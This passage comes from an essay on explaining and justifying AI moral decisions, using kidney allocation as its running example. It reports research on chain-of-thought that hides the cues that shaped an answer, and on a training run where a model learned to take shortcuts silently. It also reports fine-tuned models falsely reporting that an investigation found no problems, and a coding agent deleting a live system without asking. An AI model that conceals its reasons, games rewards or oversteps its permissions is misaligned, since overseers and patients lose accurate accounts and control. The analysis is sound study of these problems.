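| Patient who uses a wheelchair | 22 | 4 | 22 + 4 = 26 | (0.7 × 22) + 4 = 19.4 |
| Patient who does not | 20 | 4 | 20 + 4 = 24 | 20 + 4 = 24 |

Such disagreements are rare. In 980 of the 1,000 decisions, neither candidate uses a wheelchair, so the rules give the same answer. In the other 20, one candidate does, and Rule B reverses the result in 8 of them. The system matches the committee 99.2% of the time, and the network might well attribute the other 0.8% to lapses by the committee. Yet the system disagreed with the committee in 40% of the decisions involving a wheelchair user, each time to that person's disadvantage. If the sample had included no wheelchair users, the system would have matched the committee every time, and nobody could have told from the results which rule the system followed.

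As with the clinic, the network could test for this difference only if somebody suspected it, and the rules might just as easily have differed in how they treated prisoners, parents, or past kidney donors. Even if the network found the difference, it could not tell from the record which rule was better. The small clinic's case was easier in this respect, because the system was wrong about how long that clinic's patients would live, and more data could have shown the error. Rules A and B use the same survival estimates, which may all be correct. Health economists use weights like those in Rule B to compare treatments, reasoning that a year in better health is worth more. Critics object that this counts disabled people's lives for less, and no follow-up study could settle that dispute.

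Factual predictions have part of the same problem, since two models can fit all the past data and disagree about the next patient. But that patient's outcome will usually be evidence against one of them, even if nobody suspected a fault. A bad moral principle can stay in use for decades without producing anything that looks like a mistake.

### Checking a verdict without an outcome

The obvious substitute for an outcome is agreement among well-informed people. DeVita describes such a proposal by the philosophers Walter Sinnott-Armstrong and Joshua Skorburg. Researchers would survey people about which features of a case matter morally, remove the features that people chose only because of bias, and train a system on the corrected judgements within limits set by ethical rules. For kidney allocation, Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg count medical compatibility, age, health, organ quality and waiting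 time as relevant, and race, gender and religion as irrelevant. They treat alcohol abuse and a history of violent crime as controversial.

This gives the network a usable standard for part of the decision. If the system ranked patients lower because of their religion, almost everyone would call that an error without waiting for an outcome. The standard doesn't help where informed people disagree, and people can also agree for a bad reason. A panel of people without disabilities might all underestimate how good life in a wheelchair can be, and unanimously approve Rule B. Pearlman and Williams (2022), in *Why You Ought to Defer*, argue that people outside a marginalised group have a duty to defer to its members about their experience of marginalisation, though other considerations can outweigh that duty. If they are right, the panel should have listened to disabled patients before it accepted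 a weight of 0.7.

A more demanding check is reflective equilibrium, a method associated with John Rawls. People start from judgements they feel sure of about particular cases, look for principles that would account for them, and revise whichever seems less plausible when the two conflict. The committee might feel sure that nobody should be denied a kidney just because she uses a wheelchair, notice that Rule B sometimes has this result, and reject the rule. Or it might think about dementia and chronic pain and conclude that quality of life should sometimes count. This method can expose a mistake that everyone shared. But the committee can use it only with a principle that someone can state. If it has only a list of rankings, it must first guess the principle, and both rules fit nearly all the rankings.

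So people can check moral verdicts, but they do it largely by examining reasons, and a track record is a poor replacement for that.

Defenders of opaque systems can reply that people often accept unexplained moral verdicts from each other. An English or American jury does not normally give reasons for a guilty verdict, even when it had to decide whether someone used reasonable force, and an ethics committee may simply vote. These examples show that institutions can function while leaving many decisions unexplained. But these are also social decisions, as Maclure says of judges' rulings. A judge keeps prejudicial evidence from the jurors, who have to persuade one another, and an inspector could ask committee members about their arguments afterwards. The network can copy some of these protections, such as by removing religion from the records it gives the system. But it can't ask anyone what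 the arguments for Rule B were, because nobody argued for it.

### Taking someone's word about right and wrong

Philosophers were arguing about unexplained moral verdicts from other people before AI could give them. In an example from Alison Hills's *Moral Testimony and Moral Epistemology* (2009), Eleanor enjoys meat but has begun to wonder whether eating it is wrong. She asks a friend whose judgement she trusts. The friend says it is wrong, and Eleanor believes this without thinking further. Few people would object if she took a friend's word on whether a mushroom was poisonous, but many find it odd to do so on a moral question.

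*Moral Testimony* (Hills 2013) calls moral testimony "pure" if it comes without supporting reasons. Hills accepts that a listener may gain knowledge from it, but thinks the listener will lack moral understanding, which consists of six abilities. People who understand why an action is wrong can follow someone else's explanation and give one in their own words. They can draw the conclusion from the reasons and give the reasons for the conclusion, and they can do both in similar cases. People mostly acquire these abilities by practice, so testimony rarely passes them on.

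Hills values this understanding partly because it helps with new cases and partly because of moral worth. An action has moral worth if it is right and the agent does it for the reasons that make it right. A shopkeeper who gives correct change only because somebody told him to does the right thing, but not for the reasons that make it right. Hills still allows that people with poor moral judgement may do better to defer to someone wiser, though this falls short of an ideal.

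Sarah McGrath thinks theories of morality have to explain why moral deference seems odd. If there are moral facts, some people are presumably better than others at discovering them, and deferring to those people should seem no stranger than deferring to a geographer. In *The puzzle of pure moral deference* (2009), she proposed that it seems stranger because moral experts are hard to identify, since we can't check their answers without relying on our own moral reasoning. In *Skepticism about Pure Moral Deference* (2026), she defends an explanation closer to Hills's, that people who purely defer can't do the right thing for the reasons that make it right. She tests this explanation on cases involving artificial moral advisers.

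Sliwa (2012) argues in *In defense of moral testimony* that the puzzle comes from badly chosen examples. A man who phones a friend to ask whether he should ruin his suit to save a drowning child is alarming because he doesn't already know the answer, but given his ignorance, phoning is the best thing he can do. Asking for moral advice seems fine in more ordinary cases. A couple who know their own interests could distort their judgement might ask a friend whether it would be fair to request more wedding money from the richer set of parents. Other people may also be better at recognising bullying or sexism. To the objection that moral experts are hard to check, Sliwa replies that people cannot check each other's eyesight without using their own senses either, and that if the lack of an independent check ruled out trusting a friend on moral questions, it would also rule out trusting oneself.

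Enoch (2014), in *A defense of moral deference*, argues that people have a duty, at least when other things are equal, to minimise their risk of acting wrongly, and so are sometimes morally required to defer to someone who judges better. He also suggests that unease about moral deference is part of a wider unease about relying on opaque evidence in moral matters. *Moral Deference and Deference to an Epistemic Peer* argues instead that moral deference seems suspicious for the same reason as deference to an epistemic peer, someone no better placed to judge than oneself.

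Sliwa's defence of moral testimony applies better to Eleanor's friend than to the kidney system. She says that people often do well to ask a trusted adviser "What makes you think so?", because it is an easy way to find out whether the adviser has thought the problem through. The coordinator cannot put that question to an opaque system. Sliwa also accepts that testimony cannot settle controversial questions. If respected experts disagree about whether a painting is a real Monet, its owner cannot just believe one of them, and she thinks Eleanor is in the same position about meat. How to weigh survival against waiting is controversial in the same way, so even Sliwa's view gives the coordinator little reason to rely on the system for that judgement.

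The dispute also affects how much weight agreement among judges should carry. Fritz, in *What Pessimism about Moral Deference Means for Disagreement*, notes that if deference is distinctively problematic in ethics, that seems to support the bold conclusion that moral disagreement generally does not require anyone to revise their beliefs. A committee member who accepted that conclusion could keep her view unchanged even if all nine of her colleagues disagreed with her. It seems more sensible for her to treat their disagreement as a reason to reconsider, and she can still make up her own mind.

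### When an official defers

Eleanor is deciding what she herself will eat, whereas the transplant coordinator who follows an opaque ranking is deferring to it on whether someone else gets a kidney. This difference affects how strong each argument is.

Moral worth seems to matter less. If the system judged better than the coordinator, it would be self-indulgent of her to ignore it so that her own actions could have moral worth, and patients would be worse off. Sliwa thinks someone who refused reliable advice for such a reason would deserve more blame. The patient in ninth place wants a fair decision and has no obvious claim to a coordinator with admirable motives.

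The abilities on Hills's list matter more. A coordinator who understood why the patient came ninth could explain the reasons in her own words. She could tell whether they would still hold if the patient's dialysis date turned out to be wrong, and what they implied for the next patient, who uses a wheelchair. A coordinator who only trusts the ranking can do none of this. Hills presents these abilities as part of a virtuous person's character, but they are also most of what an official needs to answer to someone. They also explain why an intelligible system would be different. It would give the coordinator its real reasons, which she could assess, and Hills doesn't object to advice that the listener critically assesses.

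*What we owe to decision-subjects* (Grant, Behrends and Basl, 2023) argues that decision-makers owe epistemic and practical duties of consideration to the people they decide about, and that automated systems sometimes violate these duties. In the kidney case, the network would presumably owe the patient an effort to find out what bears on her claim and to give it proper weight. This explains better than moral worth does why an official's deference might wrong her. It also means that the network could wrong her by failing to consider her properly, even if it ranked her correctly.

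Enoch's duty to minimise the risk of wrongdoing seems stronger for officials, because other people bear the risk. A coordinator who knows that she tends to favour articulate patients ought to look for a better judge than herself. But she needs reason to think that the system is more likely to be right, and a record that fits both Rule A and Rule B gives her little reason to think so about the moral part of the question. The duty also assumes that other things are equal, and they are not if deferring leaves nobody able to tell the patient why she lost.

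Sliwa describes another way deference can go wrong. Susan asks her mother for advice before every hard moral decision and blames her mother whenever the decision turns out badly. Sliwa says Susan isn't really seeking moral advice, because she wants someone else to decide for her. A hospital network could buy a ranking system for the same reason.

Still, officials defer constantly, and this is usually good. A coordinator who follows the present American rules may be unable to defend the cut-off scores herself, but the rules protect patients from her whims. She can also refer a patient to the people who wrote the rules, as the nurse who follows hospital guidelines can. If the system has learned Rule B on its own, she can't do this, because nobody wrote the rule.

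Over time, machines that offer moral advice may also leave people less skilled at moral judgement, a risk Landes, Voinea and Uszkai consider in *Rage Against the Authority Machines*. A coordinator who has followed rankings for ten years, for example, may no longer notice an unfair one. They argue that artificial advisers improve people's motivation by inspiring them to act morally, not by merely telling them what to do.

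### Does somebody have to feel the weight of the decision?

Some philosophers deny that a machine can make moral judgements. Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser argued in 2015 that moral judgement requires at least one of several capacities, such as moral imagination or the ability to perceive certain facts as moral considerations, and that robots cannot have these even in principle. Their claim looks less secure now that language models can discuss principles and cases at length, although writing about a moral consideration may be quite different from being moved by one.

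Robert Sparrow, whose argument about autonomous weapons concerned responsibility, has since argued that people should follow moral advice only from someone with the authority to give it, according to Nikolaj Møller's summary in Media Evolution's *On AI Moral Advisors for Sustainability*. In Sparrow's view, this authority requires wisdom, compassion and trustworthiness, which people recognise from facial expressions, body language and tone of voice, and machines have none of these. Møller replies that readers recognise wisdom in books, and that a paralysed veteran who speaks through a machine could be an excellent adviser. He also imagines Henry, a shy man with no moral authority whose family rightly follow his advice because his judgement is so good, and concludes that good judgement is what matters.

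He seems right about faces and voices. But Sparrow also thinks a moral adviser must be able to stand behind what she says, and the author, the veteran and Henry can all do that. If Henry's advice ruins his sister's marriage, she can confront him about it.

Susienka's *Bearing the Moral Weight* focuses on the special duties that people such as doctors and judges have to the patients and defendants in front of them. When they make a life-changing decision, Susienka thinks, someone must "bear the moral weight" of it, even if it is correct. This means endorsing the decision for this particular individual, knowing what it will do to her life. A judge who reads out a sentence that a computer has calculated is only reporting it. Without the endorsement, the individual does not get what the philosopher Stephen Darwall calls recognition respect, the respect people are entitled to simply as moral agents.

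Susienka thinks the people who delegate also lose something. A judge who has to impose a harsh punishment on someone in the courtroom may start to ask whether the law is right. People who delegate such decisions get out of the habit of asking this, and may stop seeing themselves as responsible for how their society treats its members.

If this is right, intelligible reasoning would not be enough. The network could replace its system with Rule A, print the rule on one page and send the patient her score with the arithmetic shown. She would understand the rule and could check every number, but perhaps nobody would have thought about what another year of dialysis would mean for her. Susienka says her worry would remain even with progress on bias, explanation and accountability. Anyone who did endorse the patient's place would presumably need a reason for it, so Susienka's view adds to the demand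 for reasons and does not replace it.

Her argument also counts against much that seems fair about existing rules. One merit of the American scoring system is that its drafters never thought about any particular patient. A decision-maker who looked closely at each candidate might favour those who were charming or who brought their children. With thousands of people on the list, it is unclear how anyone could bear the weight of each person's rank. Susienka objects that statistical judgements treat people as data points and that probability reveals nothing about an individual case. But a doctor's prognosis also relies on what happened to similar patients, and nobody thinks a doctor disrespects a patient by giving her one.

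Susienka claims a right to a human decision only in some high-stakes cases, and would leave public debate to settle which. Her argument is most convincing where one person has a duty to another, as when a doctor considers whether to stop treating someone. It is less convincing for kidney allocation, because the network has the same duty to everyone on the list. The network might give a patient much of what Susienka wants if the people who wrote the rule took seriously those who would lose under it, and if a doctor who knew the patient told her the result and could defend it.

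### What people want from a system that allocates kidneys

Some of the researchers who interviewed people about kidney allocation have since asked a larger group what sort of reasoning they want from AI. Keswani, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, surveyed 150 Americans online and excluded eight who had finished unusually quickly or slowly. The participants read about three imaginary types of system:

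- "Process-hidden" AI cannot give an accurate account of how it reached its output.
- "Machine-reasoning" AI gives an accurate account, but its reasoning can feel foreign and is very different from the user's own.
- "Human-reasoning" AI gives an accurate account, and its designers meant its reasoning to mirror that of a thoughtful, informed person.

Participants were asked to assume that all three types of AI were equally accurate. About 87% could imagine situations in which they would prefer human-reasoning AI. A clear majority chose it for five of the 16 tasks, including medical allocation, bail, military targeting and advice on moral dilemmas. Participants tended to favour machine-reasoning AI for fixing software, assessing investment risk and flagging credit card fraud. Weather forecasting was among the tasks for which they were least likely to have any preference. This is roughly what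 one would expect if people cared most about reasons where later events cannot show who was right. But the moral tasks also had the highest stakes, so the survey cannot show whether the stakes explain the preferences instead.

The participants then imagined being a hospital administrator who uses AI to allocate kidneys when staff are short, and answered similar questions about a self-driving car that cannot avoid harming someone. Most thought accuracy was essential. Over a quarter thought it essential that the system make the decision they would make with enough time and information, and another quarter thought this very desirable. More than half rated truthful explanations, and explanations they could easily understand, as essential or very desirable.

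Finally, participants ranked six systems that differed in their type of reasoning, how easy they were to understand and whether the user could modify them. The overall order was the same for kidneys and cars. Human-reasoning AI that was easy to understand and modifiable came first. The same system without the ability to modify it came second, ahead of machine-reasoning AI that was both easy to understand and modifiable.

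Accuracy was equal throughout, so these results don't show how many correct decisions people would give up for reasoning they recognise. The description of the human-reasoning AI also favoured it somewhat, since most people would accept a thoughtful, informed adviser. Participants took the role of the administrator, and a patient might be less keen on a system that reasons like the administrator, particularly if she uses a wheelchair and the administrator has never thought much about disability.

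To make the six systems equally accurate, Keswani and colleagues had to decide what accuracy meant in choosing who gets a kidney. They defined it as how well the system's decisions matched those the participant would make with enough time and information. By that measure, a system with better moral judgement than the participant would have counted as less accurate.

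## Do AI explanations report what actually produced the decision?

When Keswani and colleagues surveyed people about kidney allocation, they asked respondents to imagine AI systems that accurately explain their own reasoning. Real systems may not do this. The hospital network could send the patient a clear letter saying she was ranked ninth because of her age and test results, when the real reason was her clinic. An explanation is faithful only if it correctly reports what produced the decision. Engineers can explain an opaque system's output with a post hoc method or, if the system is a language model, read the reasoning it writes before its answer.

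### How the post hoc methods work

The best-known post hoc methods change the input, run the system again and compare the outputs, without examining the system's internal workings.

LIME, short for "local interpretable model-agnostic explanations", builds a simple model that only has to imitate the system for cases like the patient's. It makes many altered copies of her record, perhaps one with a lower age and another with less time on dialysis, and runs them all through the system. Then it fits a linear model to the results, giving more weight to copies that closely resemble her real record. The linear model assigns points to each factor so that the points add up to roughly the scores the system gave. These points are the explanation, for instance six points off her score for her clinic and two points added for each year of waiting.

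This works if the system behaves almost like a straight line near the patient's record, as a short stretch of a curve does. Someone has to decide how near is near enough. LIME also alters the copies at random, so it may explain the same decision differently each time. Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul (2026), in *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements*, rated ten post hoc methods from 1 to 5 on several properties, and gave LIME a 1 for stability. (The ratings are their own judgements, based on the literature and a first draft by ChatGPT, so they are only a rough guide.)

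SHAP uses a formula that the mathematician Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 for dividing a team's winnings fairly among its members. Here the team members are the facts in the patient's record. SHAP starts from a reference record, such as an average patient's, and swaps in her own facts one at a time, noting how far the score moves at each swap. The effect of a swap can depend on which facts are already in place, so SHAP averages each fact's effect over every possible order. For a record with *n* facts, the value of fact *i* is

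(1/*n*!) × the sum, over all *n*! orders, of (score just after swapping in *i* − score just before).

These values always add up to the difference between her score and the reference score. Calculating them exactly soon becomes impractical as the number of facts grows. A record with 20 facts has over a million possible mixtures of her facts and the reference's, so programs usually estimate the values. Sovrano and colleagues gave exact SHAP values top marks for picking out the factors that matter and ignoring the rest, but warn that the estimates can be less faithful.

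Swapping can also create patients who could not exist. If SHAP changes the clinic but not the postcode, the system may have to score someone who lives in a remote village and attends a clinic 300 miles away. Its training data included no such patient, so its score for her may mean very little.

A counterfactual method searches for the smallest change to the record that would reverse the decision. This requires a way to compare changes, such as whether being a year younger is a smaller change than attending a different clinic, and assumptions about which facts can change separately. One such method, DiCE, looks for several different counterfactuals for each decision.

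### One score and three explanations

A very simple system shows how these methods can mislead even when they work as intended. Suppose a lender gives an applicant a score of 10 if she has both a steady job and no arrears, and 0 otherwise. An applicant who has no steady job and is in arrears scores 0. SHAP compares her with an ideal applicant, who scores 10, and changes the two facts in each possible order:

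| Order of changes | Effect of having no steady job | Effect of arrears |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Job first, then arrears | 10 to 0, a change of −10 | 0 to 0, no change |
| Arrears first, then job | 0 to 0, no change | 10 to 0, a change of −10 |
| Average (the SHAP value) | −5 | −5 |

The attribution correctly shows that both factors matter equally and that together they account for all ten points between her and the ideal applicant. But she could easily conclude that getting a steady job would earn her five points, when it would earn her nothing because she would still be in arrears.

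She would get the same SHAP values if the lender were more lenient, giving 10 points to anyone with either a steady job or no arrears. She would still score 0, the ideal applicant would still score 10, and each factor would still get −5. But fixing either problem would now earn her all 10 points. So the same explanation fits a lender who requires her to fix both problems and one who requires her to fix only one.

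The values also depend on the choice of reference. If half of all applicants have a steady job and half, independently, have no arrears, the average score under the strict rule is 2.5. With that average as the reference, each of her problems gets a value of −1.25.

LIME's result depends on how much less weight it gives to altered copies of her record. If all four possible applicants count equally, the best-fitting linear model gives five points for a steady job and five for having no arrears. If each change to her record divides a copy's weight by ten, the model gives about 0.9 points for each. The smaller figure is more accurate for her, since neither change would help by itself.

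A counterfactual explanation works best in this example. She learns from it that she would have scored 10 with a steady job and no arrears, which is true and something she can act on. But counterfactual explanations can leave out relevant factors. Suppose the kidney patient would have come first at another clinic, and would also have come first if she had been 52 instead of 61. The network could send her only the second statement, and she would never learn that her clinic affected the decision. Sovrano and colleagues gave DiCE a 5 for naming only factors that matter, but a 3 for naming all of them.

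### Testing the reasoning that language models write

Many language models now write out step-by-step reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. If the network used such a model to rank patients, it would have a plain-English explanation written before the decision. But the model's answer can depend on something in the input that its reasoning never mentions, much as people can sincerely give the wrong reason for a choice.

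Researchers commonly test for this by planting a cue:

1. The model answers a multiple-choice question, and the researchers record its answer.
2. They ask the same question again with a cue that points to a different option, such as a statement that a Stanford professor believes the answer is C.
3. They keep only the cases in which the model switches to C.
4. They check whether its written reasoning acknowledges the cue.

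The faithfulness rate is the share of these switched answers for which the reasoning acknowledges the cue.

In 2023 Turpin and colleagues showed that language models could follow a supposed expert's suggestion without mentioning it. Later models had the same problem. In 2025 Chen and colleagues found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged cues that had changed its answer only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39%.

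Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, extended the test to 12 models that anyone can download, using 498 exam questions. Cues switched the answer in 10,276 cases, and the reasoning acknowledged the cue in 69.7% of them. The rate ranged from 39.7% for the worst model to 89.9% for the best, and had little to do with the models' size. It also depended on the kind of cue:

| What the cue claimed | Share acknowledged |
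| --- | --- |
| The model had chosen this option in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believed this option was right | 53.9% |
| A tag attached to the question gave this option as the answer | 69.9% |
| The automatic grading system expected this option | 77.7% |
| Someone had obtained the answer key without permission | 79.4% |

The two lowest rates are for cues that exert social pressure. This is worrying for a hospital, where a doctor's note in the record might show which patient the doctor favours.

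The higher overall rate does not necessarily mean that models became more honest after 2025. Young's cues were more explicit than Chen's, and DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in Young's test. The result also depends on how acknowledgements are identified. Young used another language model as the judge. A procedure that searched for telltale phrases and sent unclear cases to a panel of three models gave an overall rate of 82.6%.

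The reasoning is also more informative than the final answer, which is the part users normally read. Using a rough keyword count, Young found that about 87.5% of the reasoning texts acknowledged the cue, but only 28.6% of the answers did. One OpenAI model acknowledged it in 93% of its reasoning texts and in none of its answers. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) uses the same data and reports that the reasoning and the answer diverged in 55.4% of cases, ranging from 19.6% to 94.7% across models. So if the network sent the patient only the model's answer, it should at least keep the full reasoning for anyone who investigates her complaint.

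Exam questions with planted hints are not much like decisions about people. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) describes a method for finding unmentioned influences on a model's decisions about job interviews, loans and university places. The method uses language models to help test many candidate factors, and keeps those that significantly change the decisions but don't appear in the written reasoning. This could help the network find influences that nobody suspects, but only if they are among the candidates tested.

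Asking a model in general terms what it considers relevant is a poor substitute for testing it. In *Digital Gatekeepers* (2025), which used older models such as GPT-3.5, the models' answers to interview questions included the statement that gender should not influence immigration decisions, but the models slightly favoured women when choosing between applicants. The statement, which may well be right as a principle, does not describe how the models decided.

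A correct answer does not show that the explanation is faithful. *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (2026) finds no consistent link between how faithful a model's reasoning is and whether its answer is right, although less faithful answers tended to be more uncertain. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) notes that a medical explanation can be correct and complete even though the stated reasoning did not cause the answer. A doctor who checks the explanation against a list of what it should contain will not detect this. Detecting it requires an intervention, such as deleting a test result and seeing whether the answer changes.

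### Omissions and falsehoods

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2025) argues that cue tests mistake incomplete explanations for unfaithful ones. A short text cannot describe everything that happens in a large model, so reasoning that leaves out a cue may still be accurate about the rest.

They support this with three kinds of evidence, the first of which comes from applying other tests to reasoning that had failed the cue test. One test replaces all the reasoning with three dots, and another makes the model forget the knowledge used in a single step. If the answer changes, the reasoning presumably mattered. Some models passed one of these tests in more than half of the cases where they hadn't mentioned the cue.

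Zaman and Srivastava then had models answer the same questions many times. One small model given the professor cue had nearly a 90% chance of mentioning the professor at least once in 16 attempts. But extra attempts made little difference to whether the small models mentioned cues hidden in tags or formatting.

Finally, they took reasoning that a model had written after seeing the professor cue but that did not mention the professor. When they attached it to the original question without the cue, the model became more likely to choose the professor's answer. So the reasoning carried some of the cue's influence and was not just a justification added after the model had already chosen its answer.

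The results from repeated attempts are the weakest of the three. A model that mentions the professor in one of every eight attempts has about an 88% chance of doing so at least once in 16, but the kidney patient would normally get only one explanation. The network could generate many explanations of the same decision and look for factors that appear in only a few, but it would still have to test whether those factors affected her rank.

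The other results do show that an unmentioned cue does not prove that the reasoning is false. How often it is false remains uncertain because the tests disagree. *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026) notes that faithfulness cannot be measured definitively unless researchers already know how the model reasoned. The existing tests are all substitutes for such a measurement, and people's impressions of whether reasoning is faithful may also be unsound.

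Suppose the network uses a language model, and the model writes that the patient's heart tests suggest she would not live long after a transplant. This explanation is false if the heart tests had no effect on her rank, and true but incomplete if they lowered it a little and her clinic lowered it a lot. The clinic's poor record could also have led the model to describe ordinary heart results as alarming, and that description could have lowered her rank. The written reasoning would then have contributed to the decision, as in Zaman and Srivastava's experiment, but it would leave out the clinic's influence.

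Every explanation leaves something out, and most omissions are harmless. The patient does not need to know that her blood type made her compatible with the donor, because that is true of everyone on the list. An omission matters if the missing fact would change her view of whether the decision was justified, as the clinic would. An omission can also make the explanation false, as when the letter gives her heart tests as the main reason for her rank but leaves out a more important one.

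Falsehoods are easier to check for than harmful omissions. The network can change the patient's heart results and see whether her rank moves. To find out whether the letter leaves out something important, the network has to search through everything the letter does not mention.

### How training and instructions change the stated reasons

Training meant to fix omissions in a model's written reasoning can make them worse if it rewards reasoning that looks good. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google that penalized the model for taking shortcuts, which are ways to earn a high grade without doing the task properly. The penalty was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Openly discussed shortcuts fell by 61%, but the share that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

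Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes more details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Signs of shortcuts in the solutions became 26% more common during the run. In a comparable run without the penalty on the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before, which suggests that the penalty caused the model's silence about them. The penalised run was small and was not part of any production model, so the exact figures may not apply elsewhere. Google gives it as an example of why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

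The network could make the same mistake. Suppose its reviewers objected whenever the reasoning mentioned a patient's clinic, and the developer trained the model to avoid their objections. The model might stop mentioning clinics but still use them to rank patients, and the reviewers would think they had solved the problem.

Organisations can also change a model's stated reasons by fine-tuning it (training it further on a smaller set of examples) or by giving it a system prompt (a standing set of instructions). Nguyen, Kok-Shun and colleagues (2026), in *Follow the Norm*, tested both methods on three fairly small models. They fine-tuned one version of each model on rules of thumb about fairness and cheating, collected largely from Reddit, and another on reversed rules that favoured self-interest. They then gave the models 100 dilemmas. In some, an AI system in a personnel department discovers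 that a candidate lost a job because of favouritism and must decide whether to tell her.

The original LLaMA model cited safety rules or professional limits in 40% of the classified responses and moral principles in another 40%. After fine-tuning on the reversed rules, it gave self-interested reasons, such as protecting someone's reputation, in 85%. A system prompt that stressed honesty and fairness made the fine-tuned model cite moral principles every time. An opposite prompt made the original model give self-interested reasons in 85% of its responses. The sample works out to 20 responses for each combination of model and prompt, so 85% means 17 responses. The reversed rules had less effect on Qwen, which still gave moral reasons about 70% of the time, and many of Pixtral's responses were incoherent.

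The fine-tuning changed what the models did as well as what they wrote. In one case, the original LLaMA model, citing transparency, chose to reveal that executives had interfered in a decision. The version trained on reversed rules chose to report that an investigation had found no problems, citing confidentiality and the risk to the company's reputation. Nguyen and colleagues worry that such clear, consistent justifications for harmful choices are harder to challenge than muddled ones.

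They accept that a model's stated reasons may not reveal what happened inside it, but argue that the reasons can still serve as its "account" in Bovens's sense, because a forum judges the explanation it receives and not the hidden process behind it. Stated reasons are useful for detecting a change in a model, since an auditor who saw a sudden increase in talk about reputations could tell that something had gone wrong in training. The argument is less convincing for a single decision, because a forum judging an official can also compare the account with documents and other witnesses, and punish the official for lying.

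The same standard would require the network to test the model's explanation of its rankings against what changes them. The network should also keep a record of the system prompt and the fine-tuning data, because whoever chose them helped determine which reasons the patient received. Otherwise staff could rewrite the prompt after a complaint and get a more acceptable explanation without changing how the system ranks anyone.

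### Looking inside the model

Written reasoning may also become a less complete record as models change. According to Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026), which relays press reports, OpenAI's Astra model was to use a technique called "recurrent depth" that lets it reason partly outside the usual sequence of steps. If more reasoning happens where nobody can read it, interpretability research, the study of a trained model's internal workings, will be needed more.

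Zaman and Srivastava used the logit lens to examine reasoning that never used cue-related words such as "Stanford" or "professor". A language model processes text in a series of layers, and the logit lens shows which words the model would be most likely to produce if it stopped at a given layer. Cue-related words still appeared among the top five candidates at some layers, often near the word "answer", near words like "however", and at the beginning of numbered steps. This suggests that the cue was affecting how the model organised its reasoning, even though the text did not mention it.

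Finding a trace of the patient's clinic inside the model would not prove that the clinic affected her rank, just as its name in a doctor's notes would not prove that it affected the doctor's decision. Researchers get better evidence by changing the model's internal activity and seeing whether the decision changes. Zaman and Srivastava cite Karvonen and Marks, who reduced racial and gender bias in language models this way in 2025. If engineers could find the pattern of activity that represents the patient's clinic, they could suppress it and run the ranking again. If she moved from ninth place to first, they would have strong evidence about what produced this decision.

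The raw results of such an experiment would mean nothing to most patients, but an expert could summarise them in a sentence the patient could use: "The system would have ranked you first if it had ignored your clinic." The network could learn much the same about a fact as simple as a clinic's name, though, by editing her record and running the system again. Looking inside the system is more useful when the influence is hard to edit out. For example, a doctor's notes might suggest in many small ways that a patient is poor, and nobody could remove them all without rewriting the notes.

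These methods work best when researchers already know which factor they are looking for. They do not yet list everything that affected a decision in words a patient could understand. They also identify only causes, so even if engineers proved that the patient was ranked ninth because of the clinic, the network would still need a reason for letting the clinic count.

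## Can a human who makes the final decision supply the reasons?

Perhaps a person can supply the reasons that the hospital network cannot get from its system. The transplant coordinator would treat the ranking as advice, make the choice herself and answer for it. The patient in ninth place would then have someone to ask, even if nobody could explain the system. Many organisations already work this way, and some laws require it.

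The coordinator can only do this job if she can notice when the ranking is wrong, so she needs some way of judging the patients apart from the ranking. She also needs the time and permission to disagree. Even when she agrees with the system, she needs reasons of her own that she could give the patient. If she confirms forty rankings in a shift because they are usually fine, she may have no such reason for any of those final decisions.

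### Control, and blame without control

The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from the debate about autonomous weapons, where people worried that a soldier might approve a computer's targets without being in control. In 2018 the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed two conditions for such control. "Tracking" requires that the people and machines together respond to the relevant moral reasons, so that their actions would change if those reasons changed. "Tracing" requires that at least one person involved in designing or using the system understands what it can do and accepts that others may hold her responsible for its effects.

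Neither condition requires a human to confirm the decision by hand, and doing so is not enough to satisfy either condition. The kidney ranking responded to the name of a clinic, which was not a relevant reason, and nobody at the network knew this. Both facts would still have been true if the coordinator had confirmed the ranking by hand.

But she would have been easier to blame. The anthropologist M. C. Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. The person takes the blame when an automated system fails, even though they had little control over it.

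Medsker and Virmani (2026), in *The accountability vacuum*, apply the idea to an accident at Amazon in December 2025. The company's coding agent, Kiro, was assigned to fix a fault in a tool that shows customers what they spend on cloud computing. It deleted the live system and rebuilt it without asking anyone, which caused a 13-hour outage in mainland China. Amazon blamed "user error", saying an engineer's permissions were too broad. Medsker and Virmani object that the engineer had no way to interrupt the deletion. Amazon had a point, since somebody set those permissions, but the permissions controlled only what the agent could do. Amazon's rule that two people must approve such changes had never covered the agent.

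Medsker and Virmani think a reviewer needs to know why a system proposes an action, what data it used and whether the action is reversible. The reviewer also needs time to consider this, and a power to refuse that is built into the system, not just written in a policy. The coordinator can refuse and usually has a few hours, but if the ranking is opaque, she doesn't know why the system proposes it.

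### Why an accurate system may not lead to good decisions

People who defend opaque systems often say that accuracy matters more than explanation because it saves lives. Buijsman (2026), in *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability*, tries to answer them on their own terms:

1. Suppose that all that matters is how many final decisions are right.
2. In high-stakes work, a person normally stands between the system and the decision. The result therefore depends on when she follows the system and when she overrules it, as well as on how accurate it is.
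3. Without explanations, people are bad at telling when to do which, and the mistakes that get through are hard to correct.
4. Good explanations would help with both problems.

So even someone who cares only about outcomes has a reason to want explanations. (Buijsman also accepts the arguments from self-advocacy and legitimacy, but this one is meant to work without them.)

Step 2 is hard to deny. For step 3, Buijsman relies on earlier experiments, but two of the most striking are weaker evidence than they seem.

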